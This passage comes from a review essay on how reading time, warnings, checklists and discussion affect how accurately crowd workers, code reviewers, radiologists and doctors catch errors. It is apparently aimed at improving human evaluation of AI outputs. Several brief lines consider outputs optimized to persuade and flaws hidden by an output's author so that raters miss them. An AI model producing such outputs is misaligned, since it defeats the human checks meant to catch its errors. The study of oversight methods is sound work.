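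The word game made it easier for pairs to settle on the right answer. Most people recognise the answers to its questions as correct once someone explains them, and workers earned an extra 25 cents if they held the right answer at the end of a discussion. Neither partner therefore had a reason to defend an answer they no longer believed. In Parrish and colleagues' reading experiments, by contrast, writers earned most when they persuaded a judge of a wrong answer, and their arguments did not help judges. It may also have mattered that those judges could not question the writers and had no training in assessing arguments.

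Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. In the task about where people lived, they attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. In principle, a worker who has learned a rule can apply it to later questions without further discussion. On four new questions, workers who had been through discussions were right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for workers who had not argued at all, but the difference was not statistically significant.

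The system starts a discussion only when two workers disagree. If all the workers overlook the same error, they give the same answer and never discuss it, so better arguments can't help.

### Seconds for a label, minutes for a reason

People who compare AI responses work at about the speed of other crowd workers. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they made 4,200 pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses. Excluding long pauses, the median comparison took 47 seconds when annotators judged which response was more helpful and 48 seconds when they judged which was less harmful.

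At 250 words a minute, a person can read 200 words in 48 seconds. He and colleagues took their conversations from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. De Langis and colleagues used the same dataset, and their items averaged 356 words. If the conversations in the two studies were similar in length, the professionals must have skimmed or skipped much of the text, as the crowd workers did.

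After finishing their comparisons, annotators in the study by He and colleagues watched a replay of their own mouse movements and explained their thinking aloud. This took a median of 210 seconds per item for helpfulness and 281 seconds for harmlessness, at least four times as long as the judgment itself. Copying a passage, by contrast, took experienced workers two seconds. The time a justification takes therefore depends heavily on its form, and explaining every step aloud is among the slowest forms.

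The annotators gave their spoken reasons after making their judgments, so the reasons could not have improved those judgments. He and colleagues chose this order so that explaining would not interfere with judging. They collected the reasons to help a language model imitate individual annotators. Given examples of an annotator's past choices, models correctly predicted whether that person would choose the first response, the second or neither on helpfulness 50% of the time, and 54% of the time when the reasons were added. The reasons evidently contain some information about how a person judges, but the experiment did not test whether people judge better when they must give reasons first.

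Preferences have no gold label, so researchers often measure agreement between raters instead of accuracy. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, raters agreed more often when they re-read, and disagreed more often when they read slowly or went back and forth between the two responses. They re-read the response they went on to choose in 38% of all trials and the one they rejected in 25%. They may have been re-reading to confirm a decision they had already made, and re-reading for that purpose is a poor way to find mistakes.

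Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure shown beside a table from a BlackBerry report. Two participants picked at random would agree about this figure 67% of the time, nearly always because both were wrong. They would agree as often about a figure that 79% of participants judged correctly, so measures of agreement can't distinguish the two cases. An output that misleads most raters in the same way may look like an easy item.

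Beck and colleagues had gold labels, so they could compare time with accuracy. The simple correlation between a participant's total time and accuracy was close to zero. But in a regression that sorted participants into four groups by time and adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors. They also rejected more of the correct figures. Everyone checked the same ten tables, so harder items can't explain why some people took longer, but more conscientious people may both take longer and check better.

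The kind of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Careful rereading can reveal a misplaced digit, but a rater who has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply it again. For such errors, talking with someone who knows the rule is a more promising use of four minutes than further reading.

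### More raters or more time for each

An employer who can afford three times as much work per item could hire three raters and take the majority verdict. If the raters' errors are independent, this improves accuracy only when each rater is right more than half the time. When each is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. But if an output misleads raters so that each is right only 40% of the time, all three are right 6% of the time and exactly two are right 29% of the time, so the majority is right 35% of the time.

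Real items vary in difficulty. In the last row of the table, raters are right 80% of the time on four items out of five and 30% of the time on the fifth, so their average accuracy is again 70%.

| Chance that one rater is right | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | Very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 70% | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% on every item | 40% | 35% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% on most items, 30% on the rest | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% |

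With the mixture, extra raters soon stop helping because most people get the remaining items wrong. Chen and colleagues report a similar limit in practice, where majority votes without argument level off at 65% on questions like the ones about where people lived. Discussion can exceed this limit because a single worker with a good argument, who would be outvoted otherwise, can persuade the others.

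The employer could instead give one rater three times as long. In the simple evidence model, where accuracy depends on the square root of time, this would raise accuracy from 70% to 82%. That is slightly better than three voters, because a single rater can let one strong piece of evidence outweigh several weak ones, while a vote records only which way each rater leaned. On a misleading output, however, accuracy would fall from 40% to 33%, so the extra time would do as much harm as the extra votes. The model assumes the rater keeps learning at the same rate, which is doubtful for someone who has already read everything or is getting tired.

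A majority vote also misses many flaws that individual raters find. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong answer. A majority finds it 35% of the time, but at least one rater finds it 78% of the time. The employer could reject an answer whenever anyone objects, but this would also cause more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objects to 10% of right answers, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them.

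When raters must quote the flaw they object to, a reviewer can check that one passage instead of the whole answer. If the reviewer reliably recognises real flaws, the employer catches nearly 78% of the wrong answers and keeps most of the right ones. This method suits subtle errors well because they are easy to recognise once someone points them out.

The arrangement still depends on someone finding the flaw first. If an output's author has hidden the flaw so well that each rater has only a 10% chance of finding it, at least one of three raters will find it 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, the reviewer has no quotation to check and the raters have no disagreement to discuss.

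## Programmers reviewing code at different speeds and with checklists

Programmers have checked each other's work for decades, and some have kept detailed records of how fast they read and how many errors they found. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure called code inspection, in which each member of a small team reads the program alone before the team goes through it together at a meeting. Most companies now use a lighter procedure, code review, in which colleagues read each proposed change on screen when it suits them and comment on the lines that worry them.

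### Reading speed and yield

The yield of a review is the share of the code's defects that the reviewers find. If they find six and testing later finds four more, the yield is 60%. Yield resembles the detection rate but counts defects instead of outputs, so a reviewer who finds five of a program's six defects has a yield of 83% even though the program is still wrong. Measured yields also tend to be too high because they leave out defects that nobody ever finds.

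According to Paulk's *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), Fagan recommended that inspectors prepare at about 100 lines an hour, and never faster than 200. At 100 lines an hour, a reader has 36 seconds for each line.

Much of the evidence on speed comes from a training course called the Personal Software Process. Developers on the course write ten programs and record every defect and the time each step takes. From the seventh program onwards, they also review their own designs and code before running anything. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Slower reviews found a larger share of the defects, even after adjustment for the developer's ability and other features of the work. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of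 the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

Paulk's earlier analysis of data from the same course gives yields on both sides of the 200-line limit for C and C++ programs.

| Average yield | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 50% | 57% |
| Code reviews, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 44% | 53% |

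The difference for C++ designs was not statistically significant. Paulk found no speed at which yield suddenly improved, so the limit of 200 is a convention. Whether a developer kept to it explained less than 5% of the variation in yield between reviews.

The search model gives a rough idea of where these yields might level off. If the slower reviewers of C code spent twice as long on each line as the faster ones, the rise from 42% to 52% implies a ceiling of about 55%. If they spent only one and a half times as long, the ceiling is about 68%. In both cases, developers would miss about a third or more of the defects however long they spent rereading their own code. Paulk's regression can't test for a ceiling because it fits a straight line, with each extra hour per thousand lines of C code adding about 3 percentage points to the yield.

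Developers on the course chose their own speed, so the gap of about 10 points in code reviews may overstate what slowing down would achieve. Paulk measured ability by how many defects a developer's first three programs still contained when testing began. That measure doesn't capture how carefully someone worked on a particular day, which could affect both speed and yield. Finding more defects may also reduce the number of lines a developer reads per hour, because they have to stop and record each one.

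The relationship is less consistent outside the classroom. Paulk also examined 162 team inspections from a long-running project that maintained a high-reliability system. In 31 of them, the team exceeded Fagan's limit of 250 lines an hour for meetings. These inspections had slightly higher yields than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other checks that a lapse in one did little harm. This would explain why few errors reached users, but not why yields didn't fall when teams went faster. The teams may have gone faster through code they knew was straightforward.

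How reviewers divide their time may also matter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, a controlled experiment on splitting up large changes, describes two eye-tracking studies in which reviewers who spent longer on a first read-through of the whole program then found the defect sooner. In these studies too, the reviewers chose how long to spend.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

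Reviewers can read every line and still miss a flaw because they are looking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. Each developer saw one of two versions, both of which accepted user input without checking it. One version inserted the user's text directly into a database command, which allows an attacker to add other commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit.

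Of the 80 developers who saw the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it. Only 14 of the 66 who saw the unchecked number (21%) reported it. Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 more developers found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in their code.

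The second review gave developers more time as well as a warning, and no group reviewed the code again without a warning. The results for an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted suggest that the warning mattered more. This bug was a special case that the program handled wrongly. In the first review, 70 developers missed it, and nobody reported it in the second. If the extra time alone had produced the new discoveries, some developers should have found the ordinary bug too. But those who noticed it may not have reported it because they had been asked about security, and eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

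In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned instructions to 150 participants before they began reviewing code. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a website and contained two security flaws. The code wrote the user's password into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

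One group received no special instructions. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a widely used security guide, and the shorter one had only the seven that applied to this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

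| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Counting both flaws, developers without the instruction found 8 out of a possible 66 (12%), and the other three groups found 127 out of 234 (54%). Braz and colleagues describe the instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of flaws found divided by the number missed. The probability of finding a flaw was between four and five times as high with the instruction.

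The checklists added little or nothing to the instruction, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. The short checklist's 7-point advantage on MD5 has a margin of error of about 21 points. More than two-thirds of those who opened the experiment left before finishing it. The checklists may have driven away different people than the plain instruction did, although the people who stayed had similar experience across groups.

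Developers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password. In the regression, the instruction had about the same effect on finding it as 100 extra units of review time. If those units are minutes, that is roughly the 96 minutes that the entire review would take at Fagan's pace of 100 lines an hour. The estimate is imprecise, because only one developer found the password without the instruction, and the developers chose how long to take. Even at the low end of the instruction's margin of error, its effect would equal that of about 45 extra minutes of review.

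The instruction may have had drawbacks that the experiment did not measure. Everyone reviewed flawed code, so the results don't show how often the instruction would lead developers to object to sound code. General suspicion can't explain the higher detection rates, since a comment counted only if it identified the flaw. But a reviewer who concentrates on security may overlook other bugs, as the second look in the earlier experiment suggests.

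Redirecting reviewers' attention does not always make them miss more defects elsewhere. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment that varied whether reviewers saw a program or its tests first. Those who saw the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the program.

### Checklists, fixed steps and assigned perspectives

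Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms, and three others in which a checklist made no significant difference. Most of these experiments compared a checklist to no guidance at all, so the checklist may have helped partly by telling people what to look for. The plain instruction in *Less is More* did that in a sentence or two.

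A checklist could also help by reducing how much a reviewer has to remember. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), an experiment on the order of files in a review, summarises research suggesting that code review often requires holding more in mind at once than working memory allows. The problem is worst for defects that a reviewer can see only by comparing distant parts of a program.

Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, an industrial psychologist, and her colleagues at the University of Zurich tested whether guidance would ease this load. They recruited 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and gave each of them three changes to review, one small and two large. One group worked without guidance, and a second had a checklist of 18 items. A third used a guided checklist, in which the software showed the same items for one piece of code at a time and highlighted that piece.

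The guided checklist was associated with a higher yield on the small change, which contained three defects, and the ordinary checklist with a higher yield on one of the two large changes, which contained nine or ten. In Horizons' *Checklists make for better software*, Wurzel Gonçalves explains that on a complex task the guided version "limits the individual approach", while reviewers with an ordinary checklist can move around the code as they see fit. Experienced reviewers seem to work this way. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which observed recommended reviewers at work, found that they use opportunistic strategies, choosing their route as they go.

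These results are weak evidence for either kind of checklist. With two kinds of guidance, three changes and two measures of performance, one or two positive results could easily arise by chance. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code, and more than half had worked over eight hours that day. They found few defects under any condition. Developers who reported a higher mental load did better, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Finding defects may take inexperienced reviewers a lot of effort, in which case a tool that makes reviewing feel easier won't necessarily make it more accurate.

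Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role instead of a checklist. Victor Basili and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for requirements documents, which describe in ordinary language what a program should do. One reviewer reads as a tester and drafts test cases, another reads as a designer and sketches a design, and a third reads as a future user. A tester who tries to write a test for "the system responds quickly" soon notices that the document sets no time limit. Reviewers find it harder to skim because their role gives them something to do with each sentence.

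Assigned roles could also reduce duplicated work. Suppose three reviewers each find 30% of the defects. If they search independently, they will find 66% in total, because some of their discoveries will overlap. If their roles lead them to entirely different defects, they will find 90%, without any reviewer becoming more accurate or spending longer.

In some controlled comparisons, reviewers who followed a set reading procedure found more defects than reviewers with checklists, but other comparisons found no such advantage. Reviewers in one comparison were more willing to use a checklist. The benefit probably depends on whether the assigned role makes people do something they would otherwise skip. An experienced tester may already think up test cases while reading, and a developer who has never designed a large system may not know what a designer would look for.

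### Reviewing changes suggested by an AI

Reviewers now also have to divide their attention between human-written and AI-suggested code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial, run in October and November 2024, of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Total time in review was 3% longer with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more suggestions. Reviewers felt responsible for checking changes that the AI had based on their comments.

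The developers of the tool treated longer reviews as a harm to avoid. In a second trial, they hid the suggestions unless a reviewer chose to open them, and reviews no longer took extra time. But reviewers may have been using that time to catch mistakes in the AI's code, in which case hiding the suggestions would save time but let more errors through. Review times alone can't show whether this happened. Wen and colleagues did measure accuracy on AI-written programs, but under only one time limit.

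### What a reviewer has to know

An instruction to look for security flaws helps only reviewers who can recognise one. The two flaws in *Less is More* were a logged password and the use of MD5. Anyone who traces what the program writes to the log can see the password, and most people know that passwords should stay secret, but a reviewer can read "MD5" without realising that using it is a flaw. Among instructed developers without a checklist, the most common explanation for missing the logged password was that they had overlooked it, while for MD5 it was a lack of knowledge or experience.

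The checklists couldn't fill this gap. A question about whether the code uses a strong method to protect passwords directs the reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to know the answer. One developer with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A few others looked the method up online, which they might not have done without the checklist. A checklist that named MD5 as unsafe would probably have worked better, but its writer would have had to foresee that exact mistake.

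Time spent fits the same pattern. Developers who took longer were significantly more likely to find the logged password, but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5. The two estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference, but we would also expect this difference if rereading helps people notice things without teaching them facts. In the search model, an instruction shortens τ. It also raises the ceiling for developers who would never have considered security, but not for those who don't recognise the flaw when they reach it.

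The unchecked number in the earlier experiment suggests that general knowledge may not be enough. It had the same root cause as the SQL injection, and a reviewer needs no special training to see that a negative number of days makes no sense. Yet after the warning, 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number found it, compared with 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection. Developers have seen many examples of SQL injection and can match new code against them, but to find the unchecked number they had to imagine how someone might misuse the program.

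AI reviewers also catch some kinds of bugs more reliably than others. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run, including a loop that ended one step too early or too late. When four AI models reviewed code without a written specification, their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing the rules of a particular business. These figures are rough because each experiment used only five functions.

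## Doctors reading scans and making diagnoses, fast and slow

Radiologists miss some tumours because they never look at them, and others because they look and take them for healthy tissue. *Errors in visual search: How can we reduce them?* (2025) sorts these errors into the usual three types, which come from work in radiology by Kundel and colleagues. In a search error, the viewer's eyes never reach the target. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly, and in a decision error, they stay on it for some time but the viewer still dismisses it. Earlier studies class 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors as failures of perception. Extra time should help most with search errors, because the viewer can cover more of the image. A doctor who diagnoses a patient from a written case has much less to search, because the findings are on the page. The difficulty is knowing which disease they indicate.

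A viewer who misses a tumour has accepted a scan they should have rejected, so the miss rate in these experiments is the same as the false positive rate.

### CT scans read at twice the usual speed

Keen (2015), in *The tradeoff dilemma*, describes a study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey of how reading speed affects radiologists' accuracy. The five radiologists were experienced in reading CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and normally took an average of 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan. Each read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed, and an experienced radiologist reviewed the reports. There were 6 major misses in 60 readings at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at the faster speed (27%). Four of the five radiologists made more major misses at the faster speed.

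Five of the 16 misses during fast reading were in the simplest scans, which had normal or uncomplicated findings and no earlier scan for comparison. Sokolovskaya and colleagues take this to suggest that hurried radiologists miss obvious as well as subtle disease.

The study had no slower condition, so it doesn't show whether ten minutes is enough. In the search model, five more minutes would cut the six remaining misses to about two if the radiologists would eventually have noticed everything they missed. The extra time would not help if they would never have recognised those six findings.

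It was also a pilot study, and two of the five radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds, so the totals depend heavily on a few people. The researchers picked scans of varied difficulty instead of a typical day's work. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya calls for a larger study at several hospitals with a case mix closer to the average workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two other specialists, Muroff and Berlin, similarly warned about generalising from a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. The radiologists also had little chance to get used to the faster pace. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, practice under a time limit improved readers' results by up to 19 points, though radiologists may have less to learn about working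 fast.

A review of past routine hospital work found no link between reporting speed and errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 27 CT scans whose reports contained errors had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to report, against 25.0 minutes for comparison scans. But the radiologists chose their own pace and may have slowed down for difficult scans. Reporting times also varied so much that a comparison of this size could easily miss a difference of several minutes.

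Hurrying probably does more harm when there is more to look at. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on how fast radiologists should read CT scans of the colon, summarises earlier research as showing that they can read examinations with one or a few images quickly with relatively little loss, but that faster reading commonly does harm when an examination has many images.

### Rare targets

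Only about 0.3% of the scans that a radiologist sees in a screening programme show cancer, and rarity itself makes targets easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for targets in images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found this low-prevalence effect with driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

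Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who see one empty image after another learn to give up sooner, which implies that making them take longer should help. In a follow-up, the team gave people "speeding tickets", penalties for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, count this among seven remedies that the team tried, including having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, and it also produced more false alarms.

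Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that when people miss a rare target, they usually do see it but have already pressed the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults search groups of 3 to 18 everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next trial. The table shows the share of tools that people missed.

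| Displays that contained a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed: first answers | Corrections allowed: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their responses, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect comes from hasty responses. But the miss rate in the last column still more than doubles as tools become rare. With only ten people in the group, the experiment could not rule out a real increase of that size.

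Later results conflict with Fleck and Mitroff's. According to Peltier and Becker, two other teams allowed corrections and still found the low-prevalence effect, and Mitroff himself later reported it. Hasty key presses may matter more in an easy task. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while Peltier and Becker's, who looked for a T among 24 similar shapes, took nearly five seconds to decide that there was no T.

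Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity affects radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cited a large study that found no significant effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, then tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

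Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because reading a set of test cases differs from clinical work in other ways. Radiologists who expect cancer in half the cases may also call more healthy scans suspicious. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments with raters, which tend to make errors common. Half of the headlines in Sultan and colleagues' experiment were false, and everyone in Braz and colleagues' experiments reviewed flawed code. A rater who meets one wrong answer in a hundred will probably miss a larger share of the errors than raters in these experiments did.

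### Longer times without more searching

Oddly, the speeding tickets failed even though people who choose to search longer find more rare targets. Among Peltier and Becker's 141 students, the time each took to call a display empty correlated strongly with accuracy on rare targets (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

One explanation is that the penalised observers waited longer without searching longer. Fleck and Mitroff point out that a person can avoid a speeding ticket by starting the search late. Keeping track of one's own speed also takes attention away from the search.

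People's minds also drift when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to report that no target was present. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The study could not randomly assign people to be distracted, so something else, such as tiredness, might cause both the wandering and the misses. Still, the result shows that a long response time can reflect mind wandering as well as a thorough search.

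Two remedies that change how people spend their time have worked better than penalties. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) added trials with frequent targets and feedback throughout the task. People then searched longer before giving up and found more of the rare targets. These scattered trials worked as well as the short bursts that Wolfe and colleagues had used, and would also let an employer monitor a searcher's performance over time.

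The other remedy is to have people point out the item most similar to the target in every display, instead of asking them whether the target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that this sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 people each. A searcher who has to name the closest match can't stop early on the assumption that there is nothing to find. A comparable rule for raters would require them to quote the most doubtful sentence in every answer, including answers they accept.

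Even attentive searchers miss some targets repeatedly. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes a test in which 22 people saw each display twice. When a display contained two clearly visible targets, they missed something both times in 4.8% of cases. The abstract describes this rate as consistent with chance, and it matches a 22% chance of missing something on each viewing. When one of the two targets was faint, people missed something both times in 17.8% of cases.

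*Errors in visual search: Are they stochastic or deterministic?* (2024) draws a similar distinction. Misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random, and reducing them takes more time and attention. Faint targets are more often missed consistently, although drawing attention to them helped somewhat. In the search model, further searching can correct random misses, but consistent misses lower the highest detection rate it can reach. Outputs optimized to persuade are likely to contain more faint flaws.

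### Told to be careful, or made to hurry

Many writers on diagnostic error blame fast, intuitive thinking and advise doctors to slow down. In 2014 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues tested this advice on residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They told some to be quick and others to be careful. The careful group took longer, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a similar trial with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. The researchers encouraged one group to consider each case carefully. They asked the other to imagine working quickly in an emergency department, and gave it less time. Here too, hurrying did not produce the expected loss of accuracy, though experience made a significant difference.

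ALQahtani and colleagues found the opposite in 2016, when they gave 42 physicians written cases and made some of them feel short of time and falling behind. According to the same review, these physicians answered significantly faster and were significantly less accurate than the others.

Both results can hold if accuracy rises steeply with time at first and then levels off. Suppose a doctor can solve 70% of a set of cases with unlimited time, and τ in the search model is 20 seconds. The doctor will solve 54% of the cases with 30 seconds for each, 67% with 60 seconds and 69% with 90 seconds. If an instruction to be careful raises the average time from 60 to 90 seconds, the effect will be too small for most experiments to detect. Pressure that cuts the average from 60 to 30 seconds will visibly reduce accuracy. Doctors who set their own pace stop when they think they have the answer, so they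 mostly stop on the flat part of the curve.

This explanation holds only if the doctors under pressure fell below some minimum time per case and the merely quick ones did not. That minimum will differ between short, simple cases and long ones. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, those with a 15-minute limit averaged 52 seconds per case and made no more errors than those with 30 minutes, who averaged 68 seconds. If both groups had the same number of cases, the second group finished in under 20 of its 30 minutes. Fifty-two seconds was evidently enough for those cases, or at least another 16 seconds did not reduce errors.

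Stress is a rival explanation, because ALQahtani and colleagues' procedure does more than take time away. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, which used the procedure in a later experiment, explains that it led residents to believe they were under ever-increasing pressure to complete the tasks. Someone worried about falling behind may reason badly even with enough time. Norman and colleagues gave their quick group an instruction to follow but no reason to think it was failing. An experiment that removed each case from the screen after a fixed time, without any message about progress, would help to separate the effects of stress from those of lost time.

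Comparing fast and slow diagnoses can't show whether extra time improves accuracy, because doctors, like other raters, tend to spend longer on hard cases. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), 117 residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on incorrect ones.

Time matters more when doctors can use it to learn something. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants first answered 16 clinical questions without help or time pressure. They got about a third right, roughly what they would get by guessing among three options. They then answered again using a search engine for medical literature.

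| Time pressure in the second stage | Right without searching | Right after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% | 10 points |
| Medium | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Low | 36% | 65% | 29 points |

The gain nearly tripled between high and low pressure, with no sign of levelling off. But these participants knew almost none of the answers at first and had a source that contained the answers. Someone with only a one-page case and their own memory will usually run out of useful information within a minute or two.

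### Listing the evidence for and against

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed deliberate reflection, a procedure that gives doctors more specific guidance on using extra time than telling them to be careful does. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings expected with that disease but absent in the patient. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

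The procedure suits errors that come from a misleading first impression. In 2010 Mamede and colleagues tested it against availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. Residents who had recently seen a disease tended to diagnose it again in similar patients who had something else. Reflection tended to counter these errors. In the evidence model, the resemblance is misleading evidence. Rereading the case in the same frame of mind would only add more of it, while listing the findings that don't fit adds evidence against the first diagnosis.

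*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that place deliberate reflection among the most effective and consistent ways to improve diagnosis. Kathryn Lambe, who led one of the reviews, also ran a trial with Hevey and Kelly, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018). In it, 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnosed fictional patients from first impressions or with a short or long form of guided reflection, but neither form made them more accurate. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023), a review, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, in which residents diagnosed cases of dengue fever, as evidence that reflection can't always correct errors due to availability bias.

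Knowledge may explain some of the difference between the trials. A doctor can list a finding as evidence against hepatitis only if they know that hepatitis doesn't cause it, and residents know more such facts than students. The students were like the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. The kind of case probably matters too, as earlier studies suggest that reflection helps with difficult cases and does little for common ones.

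*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020) tested whether knowledge of diseases reduces bias, on the grounds that attempts to improve doctors' reasoning processes had largely failed. In Brazil, 91 residents practised telling apart either the diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or those that cause jaundice, and received feedback. A week later, the researchers primed them to think of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. Without being asked to slow down or reflect, the residents then diagnosed six patients who seemed to have one of these two diseases but in fact had others. Those who had practised with the relevant group of diseases were misled less often.

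### Checklists with and without the right diagnosis

Reflecting on a diagnosis requires medical knowledge, and a checklist of possible diagnoses supplies some of it. But a checklist contains only what its writer thought to include, and no list covers every disease.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, measured what happens when the right diagnosis is missing from a checklist. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they could order any of 30 tests, from a pulse reading to a chest X-ray, before typing in a diagnosis. A control group did only this. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right one for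 three of the six patients. These students knew the list might not include the right answer.

| | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis was right | Time per case | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list or instruction | – | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Write down and rank diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| The same, with a list that lacked the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |
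| The same, with a list that contained it | 89% | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |

Writing down alternative diagnoses made no significant difference to accuracy. A list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 points. When the list lacked it, accuracy was 6 points lower than in the control group, but this difference was well within the margin of error. After adjustment for case difficulty, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9.

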